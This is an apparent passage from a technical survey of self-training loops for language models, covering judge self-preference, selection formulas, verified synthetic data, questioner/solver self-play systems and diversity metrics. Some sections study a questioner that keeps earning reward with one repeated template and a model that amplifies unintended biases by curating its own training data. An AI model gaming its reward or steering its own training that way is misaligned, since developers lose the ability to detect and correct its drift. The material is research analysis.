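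Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experimental designs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. On a mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 32.9% of the vote, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points.

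Some larger models did prefer their own answers. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B, though the models had answered only 50 and 58 of the questions wrongly. Most of the judges were also fairly old models.

Later tests of self-preference have had conflicting results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant self-preference on any aspect of quality after controlling for other explanations, although the judges varied considerably. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers. The bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 on a scale based on rank, and it wasn't larger for models that wrote better answers.

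The medical study measured whether a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. A model that writes cautiously and rates cautious answers highly would show a bias on this measure even if it would rank another model's cautious answer just as highly. The test by Roytburg and colleagues would remove part of that bias if the substitute answers were as cautious as the model's own. In a training loop, a preference for cautious answers can change the data whether or not it counts as self-preference.

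These tests also compare a model's answers with those of other models, whereas in many training loops the judge chooses among several answers from the same model. In those loops, a judge's preference for its own work doesn't favour any candidate over another. The range of outputs narrows if the judge prefers the model's more typical answers, which most of these experiments didn't measure. The possible link with perplexity is therefore more relevant to training loops than self-preference is, but there is less evidence for it.

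### Predicting the change from the first round

A builder can measure a judge's effect instead of assuming that the judge prefers familiar text. A 2026 project on *value dynamics*, the way a model's values change in such loops, tested a simple formula for doing this. The results need independent confirmation because they come from a five-week course project and were posted on a forum.

The author fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, so that some versions favoured risky gambles and others described themselves as writing insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on those two, and the author measured the trait again on new prompts. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure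 code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for the model's answers to three questions about its coding habits, so it didn't test the model's code.

The formula predicts the change from two quantities. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates for a prompt. *Agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. The difference between the average of the kept answers and the average of all the candidates should be

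spread × agreement.

If the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5, the difference should be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the candidates average 0.40, the kept answers should average 0.55, and so should the model's answers after training. If either the spread or the agreement is zero, the formula predicts no change.

The formula comes from animal breeding, where it has a third factor for how strict the selection is. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the best two of six makes this factor about 1, which is probably why the project could omit it. Someone who keeps the best one of a hundred would need to multiply the result by about 2.5.

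Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the difference between kept answers and all candidates. This calculation used the judge's recorded scores, so it partly described choices the judge had already made. Predicting that the model would move to the average of the kept answers gave an average error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

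A harder test is to forecast a whole run using only measurements from the first round. These forecasts missed each run's final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. However, predicting no change is easy to beat when the loop is designed to change the model. The forecasts' error grew only slightly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the change occurred in the early rounds, as it does when selection uses up variety.

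The author also added random errors to the forecast to simulate the range of possible outcomes. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run compared with 1.20), and their final values varied about as much. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

Two interventions worked as the formula predicts. In one run, the candidates were so similar that the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the trait started changing again. In another run, the model had become strongly risk-seeking, and the author replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer. This set the agreement to −1 and reversed the trend. The author tried each intervention only once.

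The largest source of error was that agreement changed during a run, because the judge kept seeing different candidates. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seeds, the trait rose in some and fell in others. A forecast that holds agreement at its first value can't predict this. The project also covered only short runs with two small models and two traits, and trained the models only by fine-tuning on selected answers. Reinforcement learning might give different results.

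### How a good checker can improve a model

Selection can also give a model information that it didn't have. If a program accepts only correct answers, the model can learn from its decisions which answers are correct, even though the model wrote them all. Feng and colleagues (2025) worked out when an imperfect checker can still lead to the best possible classifier, based on how often it accepts correct and incorrect labels. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) cites this work as part of the evidence that checked synthetic data can be much better than unchecked data and sometimes better than a full set of human-written data.

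Sheen and Zhou analysed a *linear regression* model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The model generates answers with random noise, a checker accepts those within δ of the true value, and the model retrains on the accepted answers. The checker uses the true values but outputs only whether each answer passed.

A simple case shows why training on selected outputs can work. Suppose the true answer to a question is 0, the model's answers are centred on 1, and the checker accepts anything between −0.5 and 0.5. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 3, about 12.5% of them pass, and those average about 0.01, so training on them removes almost all the error. If the standard deviation is 0.3, only 4.8% pass, and those average 0.38, because most of them lie just below 0.5. A model with more varied answers therefore learns more from the same checker. With a standard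 deviation of 30, however, only 1.3% of answers pass, which may leave too few to learn from.

Noise also affects which questions remain in the data. Suppose half the questions are like this one, and the model's answers to the other half are already centred on the truth. With a noise level of 0.3, about 90% of answers to the second kind pass, so they make up 95% of the accepted data. With a noise level of 3, they make up only 51%. Even a perfect checker can therefore produce a familiarity preference when a model's answers vary too little. Guo and colleagues' mathematics filter had a similar effect, taking just over half of its accepted solutions from the easiest problems.

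Sheen and Zhou found that a stricter checker doesn't always produce a better model. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, errors in the others remain. As the checker gets stricter, the model's total error falls at first, then rises because too few answers pass to average out the effect of those remaining errors. When training updates every parameter and the checker is strict enough relative to the noise, each round shrinks the original error by a constant factor. These results assume normally distributed data and a checker that measures every error exactly, so they don't apply directly to a language model that judges essays.

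### Why the same error rate becomes more harmful

Most real checkers accept some wrong answers. Avestimehr and colleagues showed that a fixed rate of false acceptance does more harm as a system runs out of easy discoveries. Let M be the probability that a candidate is correct and new, and U the probability that it is wrong. If the checker accepts correct candidates with probability r and wrong ones with probability δ, then the share of wrong items among the new additions is approximately

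δU/(rM + δU).

The formula assumes that the system rarely finds the same new item twice in one round. The following table uses U = 50%, r = 90% and δ = 1%. The last column shows how low δ would have to be to keep wrong items to 10% of the additions.

| Candidates that are correct and new | Wrong share of additions | Highest acceptable δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.02% |

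The checker is equally accurate in all three rows. The share of wrong items rises because correct new items become rarer while the supply of wrong ones stays the same. If the model also generated fewer wrong candidates, the checker wouldn't have to improve as much.

An ordinary audit could miss this problem. Half of the candidates in every row are correct, and most of the correct ones in the last row repeat earlier discoveries. An auditor who checks a random sample of all accepted candidates will find that only about 1% are wrong. The auditor would have to remove the repeats first to find that 85% of the additions are wrong. Accepted errors can also make similar errors more likely in later rounds if retraining rewards them. Anchoring limits this effect but doesn't remove errors already in the data.

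### Whether self-curation amplifies mild preferences

In a post about supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, Pope, Dudney and Engeler argue that a model that selects its own training data might strengthen preferences that nobody intended to select for. They imagine a model that removes "factually implausible" texts from its training data. If the model has a slight bias against a group, it may rate hostile texts about that group as more plausible and keep more of them. The next model then learns a stronger bias and filters the data more unevenly. They argue that the same could happen with factual beliefs, political attitudes and writing styles.

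Their examples are hypothetical, but the mathematics of curated loops supports part of the argument. Suppose a judge picks one answer from each pair and, when the two differ in style, prefers one style 52% of the time. Starting from an even split, that style makes up 60% of the data after 10 rounds, 88% after 50 and 98% after 100. A mild preference can therefore produce an extreme result even if it stays at 52% throughout. If the judge is also retrained on the selected data, its preference may grow, which would speed up the change.

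A modest amount of fixed outside data largely prevents this. The favoured style settles at about 59% if 10% of each round's data comes from the original even mix, and at 51% if half does. The argument applies best to long loops with little or no fixed outside data. Stored examples from earlier rounds are a less reliable safeguard because, as Pope and his co-authors point out, a system that repeatedly chooses which examples to store can amplify its own bias.

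The argument also requires the judge's choices to correlate with the trait. A model may have a preference in its own answers that doesn't affect how it judges other answers, or it may judge against that preference. The value-dynamics project showed that the judge's agreement with a trait can move the trait in either direction. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that a bias can look much stronger in a simple test than after proper controls.

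A model's preferences may carry over to the next model even if developers select synthetic data mostly for correct answers, which should have little to do with values. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that models can pick up a teacher model's intentions or attitudes from its answers even after developers filter out obvious examples of them. This would explain how a preference persists from one model to the next, but for it to grow, answers that express it would have to pass the filter more often than others.

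A builder can check for this before training by scoring the first round's candidates for traits unrelated to correctness and measuring how strongly those scores correlate with the judge's choices. This detects only traits that someone thought to score. To find others, Pope and his co-authors propose grouping the old and new models' outputs by topic or attitude, then looking for groups that come mostly from one model.

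## Letting a model set its own problems

When a system only filters a model's answers, the fixed set of questions still limits how far the training data can narrow. Some systems remove that limit by having a model, the *questioner*, write the questions too. Another model, the *solver*, learns by answering them, though in some designs a single model does both.

The questioner first writes a batch of problems. The solver answers each one several times, which gives an estimate of its success rate. The questioner earns a reward for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and training makes it write more like them. Next, the questioner writes a larger set, and the solver trains only on the problems of suitable difficulty. The improved solver finds the old problems easier, so the questioner has to write harder ones to earn the same reward.

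Choosing questions of intermediate difficulty from a fixed pool has the same purpose, but when a model sets its own problems, all the variety comes from the questioner instead of the pool.

### Checking by majority vote or by running code

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model and train them in turn with GRPO. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer to a problem counts as correct. If s is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward is

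min(s, 1 − s),

less a penalty for repetition. If all ten answers agree, the reward is 0. If five agree, it is 0.5, and if no two agree, it is 0.1. The solver then trains only on problems with a middling s. Huang and colleagues reported that this raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning.

A majority vote measures agreement, which can differ from correctness. If six of the solver's ten answers contain the same mistake, the solver trains on that mistake. Its answers may also disagree because the problem makes no sense.

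*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using problems that a computer can check. A model writes short Python programs with inputs, and running each program gives the correct output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system rejects programs that fail, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice.

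The questioner's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. The highest rewards therefore go to the hardest problems that the solver solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

| Measured rate | R-Zero's reward (rate of agreement) | Absolute Zero's reward (rate of success) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
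| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The number of attempts also affects which problems Absolute Zero rewards most. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is highest at a success rate of about 26% with eight attempts, but at about 5% with a hundred, because the solver is more likely to solve a very hard problem at least once if it makes more attempts.

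Absolute Zero started from one program that returns its input. It raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The model had already learned from a large amount of human-written code and text, so "zero data" refers only to this last stage.

To encourage variety, Zhao and colleagues show the questioner some of its past problems and ask for a different one. They also give the three task types equal shares of each batch. This prevents one type from dominating the batch, but the programs within each type can still become similar.

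### Why one template is enough

Rewarding difficulty doesn't ensure variety, because a questioner can keep a single template at the right difficulty indefinitely. Suppose every problem is an addition, and the solver gets each digit of the answer right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It solves problems with seven-digit answers about 48% of the time. If training raises its accuracy per digit to 0.99, the questioner can return the success rate to 50% by writing problems with 69-digit answers. At 0.999, the answers need 693 digits. The reward stays close to its maximum, even though the training data contain only addition.

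Changing topic is also risky for the questioner. Its first geometry problems may be much too easy or too hard, and so get less reward than another addition problem of the right length. Training would then make geometry problems rarer before the questioner had learned to set them well. A greedy bandit learner has the same problem with an option whose first rewards are low.

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) found a template of this kind in questions from a model trained with R-Zero. Many asked for the smallest n for which one polynomial is divisible by another, such as 1 + x + … + xⁿ by 1 + x + x² + x³, where the answer is 3. When Mishra sorted the questions into 128 clusters by meaning, the cluster containing these problems held 951 questions, almost 40% of the total and nearly 50 times the average cluster size.

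### Varied wording, repeated content

R-Zero's repetition penalty should discourage this. It groups the questions in a batch by the word sequences they share, then reduces each question's reward in proportion to the size of its group. But it compares only the wording, and only within the current batch.

Suppose one question asks how many rabbits are in a group of 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs in total, and another asks how many cars are in a group of 20 bicycles and cars with 56 wheels in total. The questions share few important words, but both require the same equation and have the answer 8. A questioner can avoid most of the penalty by changing the animals to vehicles, or by repeating a question from an earlier round.

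Li, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, while repetition of the underlying methods rose. They also asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of its three closest predecessors, and the share of such duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

Some increase is expected, since each round adds old questions that a new one could match. But the share fell from 59% to 53% in their own system, R-Diverse, where the stock of old questions also grew.

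R-Diverse translates each question into a short Python program, replacing names such as "rabbits" with general variables, and compares the programs. It keeps a record of earlier questions and penalises a new one for being too similar to any single earlier question or, on average, to the whole collection. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to reduce forgetting.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the 42.6 the model scored before training. R-Diverse reached 52.6 in the fifth round. Its average was 49.6 without the record of old questions and 50.5 without the comparison of methods, so both appear to help. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero declined much less, scoring 53.1 after five rounds, compared with 49.2 before training.

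The difficulty target still worked in R-Diverse. In each round, the solver that the questioner had trained against answered 47–51% of the new problems correctly. The original model's success rate fell from 47.5% on the first round's problems to 39.0% on the fifth's, so the problems became harder as well as more varied.

### When stagnation begins

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) followed R-Zero for five rounds and found that nearly all the deterioration in the questions happened between the first and second rounds. The table shows two of the changes. GPT-4.1-mini checked the questioner's answers by solving the problems independently.

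| Measure | 4B, round 1 | 4B, round 2 | 8B, round 1 | 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement among the solver's answers | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Share of the questioner's own answers that were correct | 76% | 38% | 81% | 46% |

Most problems in the second round were too easy to use, since the system trains the solver only on problems with agreement between 0.3 and 0.7. In this experiment, the questioner both lost variety and missed its difficulty target. Measures of the questioner's entropy, the problems' range of meanings, and their amount of learnable structure also settled at about this time. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so they gave no warning.

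By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger questioner's problems fell within the difficulty range, and some of those may have passed by luck. If the solver gives the same answer to a problem 90% of the time, there is about a 7% chance that at most seven of its ten answers will match. A filter like this can therefore pass a few problems that seem suitable even when nearly all the questioner's problems are too easy.

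Li and colleagues saw scores decline only after the third round. The two experiments used different settings, but they suggest that the questions can become less varied a round or two before the solver's scores fall. Dineen and colleagues therefore suggest that measures to protect variety may come too late if they start after the first round.

### Limiting the questioner's vocabulary

Their remedy, *vocabulary dropout*, removes a random part of the questioner's vocabulary for each batch. They tried removing 15% and 25% of the tokens, always keeping those needed to format a problem. With 25% removed, a fixed phrase of ten different tokens is available in only about 6% of batches, so the questioner can't rely on the same wording.

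The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five rounds. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov are the entropy controls from Cui and colleagues, applied here to the questioner.

| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| R-Zero with KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero with Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| R-Zero with 15% of tokens removed | 39.3 | 41.1 |
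| R-Zero with 25% of tokens removed | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Dropout clearly helped the larger model, but the smaller one gained a point at most and did worse with the stronger setting. These are averages over three runs, and scores on some tests varied considerably between runs. The entropy controls raised the larger model's scores but left the form of its questions almost unchanged. Raising the questioner's temperature to make its output more random failed, because at 1.5 or above it couldn't fill a batch with valid problems.

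The added variety came with more mistakes. Among the larger model's problems in the difficulty range, 32% had correct answers without dropout and 23% with it. In this version of R-Zero, the solver trained on the questioner's stated answers, so most of its training answers were wrong in both cases. The solver still improved, perhaps because GRPO can strengthen abilities a model already has even when the rewards are unreliable. Dineen and colleagues cite earlier work for this effect. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the solver learned anything from the content of its problems.

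In a second experiment, Dineen and colleagues kept only the problems from the last round whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the dropout problems averaged 41.3 on seven tests, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero problems. This is better evidence that the problems themselves had improved, but dropout also produced about twice as many correct problems in the difficulty range, which may explain part of the gain.

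Dropout doesn't suit every arrangement. When an 8-billion-parameter questioner wrote for a 4-billion-parameter solver, it lowered the average by 1.4 points.

### Rewarding neglected topics

Mishra's system, Prism, rewards the questioner directly for covering neglected kinds of problem. Before training, it sorts the problems in the training part of MATH, a human-written collection, into 128 clusters by meaning. It then assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps count. If p is the solver's rate of agreement and v is the cluster's visit count divided by the average count, the reward is

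g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−v)), where g(p) = 1 − |p − 0.75|/0.4.

The reward is zero if p is below 0.5 or above 0.9. At p = 0.75, g(p) is 1, so a question from an unvisited cluster has a reward of 1 + 5 = 6. The reward falls to 1 + 5/e, or about 2.84, for a cluster with an average number of visits, and to about 1.25 for one with three times the average.

| Past visits to the cluster | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
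|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 6.00 | 3.75 |
| Average | 1.06 | 2.84 | 1.77 |
| Three times the average | 0.47 | 1.25 | 0.78 |

An easy question on a new topic can thus earn more than an ideal question on a familiar one, which encourages the questioner to try topics on which it can't yet write good questions. A question that is far too easy or too hard earns nothing, however unusual its topic. The questioner can't regain the bonus by returning to a topic a round later, because old visits lose only 1% of their weight per update and the whole run has 24 updates.

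Prism also starts each round's questioner as a copy of the latest solver instead of continuing with the previous one. This should keep the questioner's narrowing from building up in its parameters, much as restarting from the base model does in a self-consuming loop.

The original model's questions covered 89 of the 128 clusters. After training, R-Zero's covered 65 and Prism's covered 107. The ten most common clusters held 80% of R-Zero's questions and 42% of Prism's. Prism's reward used the same clusters, so its wider coverage shows that the questioner responded to the reward. Confirming that the problems became more varied in general would require a separate measure.

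Mishra compared Prism with R-Zero and other systems, and Prism scored highest on six of seven mathematics tests. It beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC, a set of school competition problems, and by 3.68 on Minerva. The following table shows how Prism's two changes affected its results on MATH-500.

| Questioner starts from | Without the topic reward | With the topic reward |
|---|---|---|
| The previous questioner | 79.60 | 80.46 |
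| The latest solver | 79.12 | 81.02 |

These differences are small for a test of 500 questions, where a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The full gain of 1.42 points is about seven questions. The result also depended on the weight given to rare topics, which is 5 in the formula. With weights of 1 and 8, Prism scored 78.32 and 78.80, both below R-Zero. If Mishra chose the weight using this test, the reported gain is probably too high.

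The results also call for caution because the work is a single-author preprint that tested one 4-billion-parameter model. Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism, but five of the seven R-Zero scores match those in Li and colleagues' paper to two decimal places. Separate runs would be unlikely to agree that closely, so the comparison may be less controlled than it appears.

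### What each remedy brings from outside

Two other systems give the questioner human-written material. SPICE retrieves passages from a large collection of documents and has the model write questions about them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduced R-Few, which includes some human-written examples in the questioner's prompt. R-Few also trains the solver on human-written problems of medium difficulty alongside the generated ones.

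| System | What comes from outside | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A program that runs code | Which programs are worth writing |
| SPICE | Documents | Subjects that the documents don't cover |
| R-Few | Human-written examples | A pull towards the examples' topics |
| Prism | Fixed clusters of human-written problems | Kinds of problem that fit no cluster |
| Vocabulary dropout | Random limits on wording | Which topics are missing |
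| R-Diverse | Separate models that compare methods | Which topics are missing |

These remedies can't be ranked by their published scores, because each team tested its models differently. Before any of this training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.8 on a set of school mathematics problems in Li and colleagues' paper, 72.6 in Mishra's, and 63.5 in Dineen and colleagues'. Mishra's table compares several systems, but most of its figures come from other papers. In the table, SPICE averages 50.6 over the seven tests, R-Zero 49.9, and the better version of R-Few 49.1.

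*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that outside examples widen the range of questions. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions under various conditions and calculated a *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. Without any examples, the best model scored 12.0. The score rose to 29.1 when the prompts drew on a whole set of 175 human-written instructions, which themselves scored 20.0. Expanding on a few examples, or repeatedly rewriting a single one, kept the score closer to that of the original set. Yu and colleagues didn't train the models on these questions, so the experiment shows how varied a loop's questions might be at the start, but not whether they would stay varied.

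None of these published loops has been shown to sustain variety indefinitely without an outside reference. R-Diverse comes closest, because it compares new questions only with its own earlier ones. But it relies on two outside models to decide what counts as similar, and GPT-4o still classified more than half of its new questions in the fifth round as duplicates. Vocabulary dropout needs no record or examples. The total range of its questions was still growing after five rounds, when ordinary R-Zero's had levelled off, but five rounds are too few to rule out a slower decline. Even *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching and uses no human-written training questions, depends on an outside search system.

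Comparing new questions with a record of past ones can steer a model away from repeating itself, but it can't show which topics are missing. A model that has never written a probability question gets no extra reward for trying one instead of an unusual algebra question. A list of topics or a collection of documents can reveal the gap. Builders who have such a list are probably safer using it from the first round than relying on a repetition penalty alone.

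### Why board games are different

The idea of a model setting its own problems owes much to programs such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. Dineen and colleagues argue that games are an easier case because their rules determine which moves are legal and who won.

To keep winning, a go program that relies on one trick has to find a better move once its opponent, often a copy of itself, learns the reply. By contrast, the questioner's reward depends on the solver's success rate, so when the solver learns to add seven-digit numbers, the questioner can switch to longer ones without needing a new idea.

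The rules of go determine the winner regardless of what either player believes. In R-Zero, the solver's own answers determine which answer counts as correct, so the questioner and solver can both earn higher rewards while the problems or answers get worse. The rules of go also define the whole task in advance, but a questioner chooses which parts of mathematics the solver trains on and loses no reward for neglecting geometry.

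Even in games, rules alone don't guarantee variety. Dineen and colleagues point out that AlphaZero adds random exploration to its choice of moves, and that other game-playing systems train against a mixture of opponents to avoid cycling through the same strategies or settling on narrow ones.

Absolute Zero falls between the two cases. Running a program shows whether the solver's answer is right, just as the rules of a game determine who won, but the questioner can still make a problem harder by adding more lines to the same program. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied Absolute Zero's method on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Dineen and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that questioners settle on a narrow set of templates. Reliable checking can therefore keep wrong answers out of the data without keeping the problems varied.

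## Measuring whether the distribution has narrowed and whether it matters

A rising test score doesn't show whether the data a system chooses are still varied, so the team building it has to measure variety separately. The team has to pick the categories for this measurement before seeing the results, because afterward it can usually find some that make the data look varied.

### Records, controls and repeat runs

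Before the first round, the builder should write a fixed list of categories of examples, including "other", and choose a method for sorting examples into these categories. If the builder retrains the sorting program halfway through, the counts may change even though the data haven't. The builder should also set aside test questions for each category, which nobody will use to choose data or models.

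In each round, the log should record what the selection rule could have chosen, what it chose, and how the error on each kind of example changed after training. If contracts make up 20% of the chosen data and also 20% of the available data, their share reflects the supply. If they make up half of the available data, the rule has reduced their share. When a model generates its own candidates, a falling share of contracts among all the candidates means that the model's outputs have narrowed, while a fall only among those that passed the filter suggests that the filter is the cause. If the rule is randomised, the log should also include each example's probability of selection, which is required for importance weighting.

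The builder then needs a control learner that starts from the same model and trains for the same number of steps on the same amount of data, drawn at random from the pool the system selected from. Without this control, the builder can't tell a loss caused by selection from one that any further training would have caused. The amount of data should match in tokens as well as documents, since a rule that prefers long documents gives its learner more text. If the system is an agent that gathers data by acting, the control should also collect its own data, because an agent that learns passively from another agent's records can perform worse than that agent even when both train on identical data.

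A single run of each learner is rarely enough to compare them. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the difference between one run of each learner has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging ten runs of each reduces the standard error to about 0.6. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, at the usual 5% significance threshold, requires about 31 runs of each.

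The builder should measure variety within each run before averaging the results. If five runs end with 95% recipes and five with 95% contracts, the pooled data look evenly split even though each run has little variety.

### Effective numbers, coverage and tail share

The effective number, e raised to the power of the entropy, can describe the categories in a dataset as well as a model's choices. A dataset that covers ten topics evenly has an effective number of 10. If one topic has 91% of the data and the other nine have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.50 and the effective number is about 1.65, although coverage is still complete because all ten topics are present.

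Very different datasets can also have an effective number of 1.65. A dataset with 80% of its data on one topic, 20% on another and none on the other eight has the same entropy to two decimal places.

| Measure | Ten topics at 10% | One at 91%, nine at 1% | One at 80%, one at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Effective number, order 0.5 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 10 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
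| Effective number, order 2 | 10 | 1.21 | 1.47 |
| Share outside the largest topic | 90% | 9% | 20% |

The *order* q sets how much weight rare categories get. For shares pᵢ, the effective number is (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), which approaches the entropy version as q approaches 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders below 1 when rare classes matter. In this example, the dataset with only two topics has lost more topics than the other narrowed dataset. It correctly scores as less varied at order 0.5, but as more varied at order 2.

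The last row of the table is a form of *tail share*, the combined share of a fixed list of less common kinds. It is easy to follow from round to round, but it can rise while most of the kinds on the list disappear, as in the last column. None of these measures shows which topic is most common. If the data moved from 91% recipes to 91% contracts, every number in the table would stay the same, so the builder should also keep the count for each topic.

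Coverage depends heavily on sample size. A sample of 100 examples from the 91% dataset contains fewer than seven of the ten topics on average, while a sample of 1,000 almost always contains all ten. Comparisons between rounds should therefore use samples of the same size.

### Wording and meaning

Category counts treat two topics as completely different and two examples of one topic as identical. The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022) and used by Yu and colleagues to compare sets of questions, allows for partial similarity. A program fills a table with the similarity between every pair of items, from 0 to 1, and divides each entry by the number of items. The score is the effective number calculated from the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and replace the category shares. Two items with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is 2 when they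 have nothing in common, about 1.38 when s = 0.8, and 1 when they are identical.

The score depends on how the program measures similarity. The question about chickens and rabbits and its copy about bicycles and cars have the same solution. If the program compares their words and finds a similarity of 0.1, the score is 1.99. If it compares their solution methods and finds a similarity of 1, the score is 1. Counting distinct words or phrases also overstates how different such questions are.

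Reasonable choices of method can give very different diversity scores for the same items. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) calculated an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0 for 73 website designs. Sorting the designs into six types, and counting each design that fitted none as its own type, gave 6.0 at order 2 and 8.0 at order 1. Cropping the pages raised the Vendi score to as much as 16.3. A score is therefore useful only when compared with another from the same procedure. The paper also warns against estimating the uncertainty by resampling with replacement, because this creates duplicates that make the data look less varied. Leaving out a few items at a time avoids the problem.

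*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures that use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning or style. The researchers built series of datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one property changed: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were from one another. A good measure should rank the datasets in each series correctly. Six measures did so almost perfectly for all three properties on artificial points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Measures that responded strongly to one property always responded to at least one other, so you can't tell from a falling score which property has changed.

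The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of items, was among those that did poorly on real text. It can rise even when variety falls. For example, points spread evenly along a line one unit long are a third of a unit apart on average. If half the points move to each end, only two distinct values remain, but the average distance rises to half a unit.

Su and colleagues recommend graph entropy, calculated from a network that links the texts, as the best single measure, followed by the Vendi score. Gu and colleagues used a log-determinant measure to compare retraining with and without restarts. This type of measure ranked differences between categories perfectly on artificial points but poorly on real sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.24. The benchmark covers only single English sentences and doesn't test whether data with a higher score produce a better model.

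### Estimating what a sample has missed

A fixed list of output kinds misses any that nobody thought to include. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the probability that the next output will be of a kind not yet seen in the sample. It equals the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 50 kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 outputs, the estimate is 5%. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces the method to wartime code-breaking.

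*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error in estimating missing mass is about 0.6/n for a sample of n. With 1,000 outputs, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish a missing mass of 5% from 30%, but not 0.1% from 1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can reliably estimate such small probabilities in relative terms without assumptions about the distribution.

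The Good–Turing estimate describes only the model that produced the sample. Avestimehr and colleagues distinguish it from the probability of generating something that is both valid and new to the whole history of the loop. Suppose a model generates 100,000 kinds of output equally often, and every one is either wrong or already in the archive. In a batch of 1,000, about 99% of the outputs will be of a kind that appears only once, so the estimate is about 99%, even though the model can't generate anything both valid and new. If a model instead repeats the same ten proofs, the estimate is close to zero, even though thousands of other proofs may remain undiscovered.

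Pooling batches from different rounds doesn't solve this, because the formula assumes independent draws from one distribution. A more direct check is to compare the latest batch with the archive and count the outputs that are both valid and new.

The rate at which a model produces new valid items normally falls even if its distribution never changes, because it tends to produce the common items first. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if the probability of the kth most common valid item falls in proportion to k^(−α), with α above 1, the number of outputs needed to find D different items grows as D^α. When α = 2, finding twice as many items takes four times as many outputs. A falling discovery rate is therefore evidence of narrowing only if it falls faster than it would under a fixed distribution.

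### Predicting the loss of a rare kind

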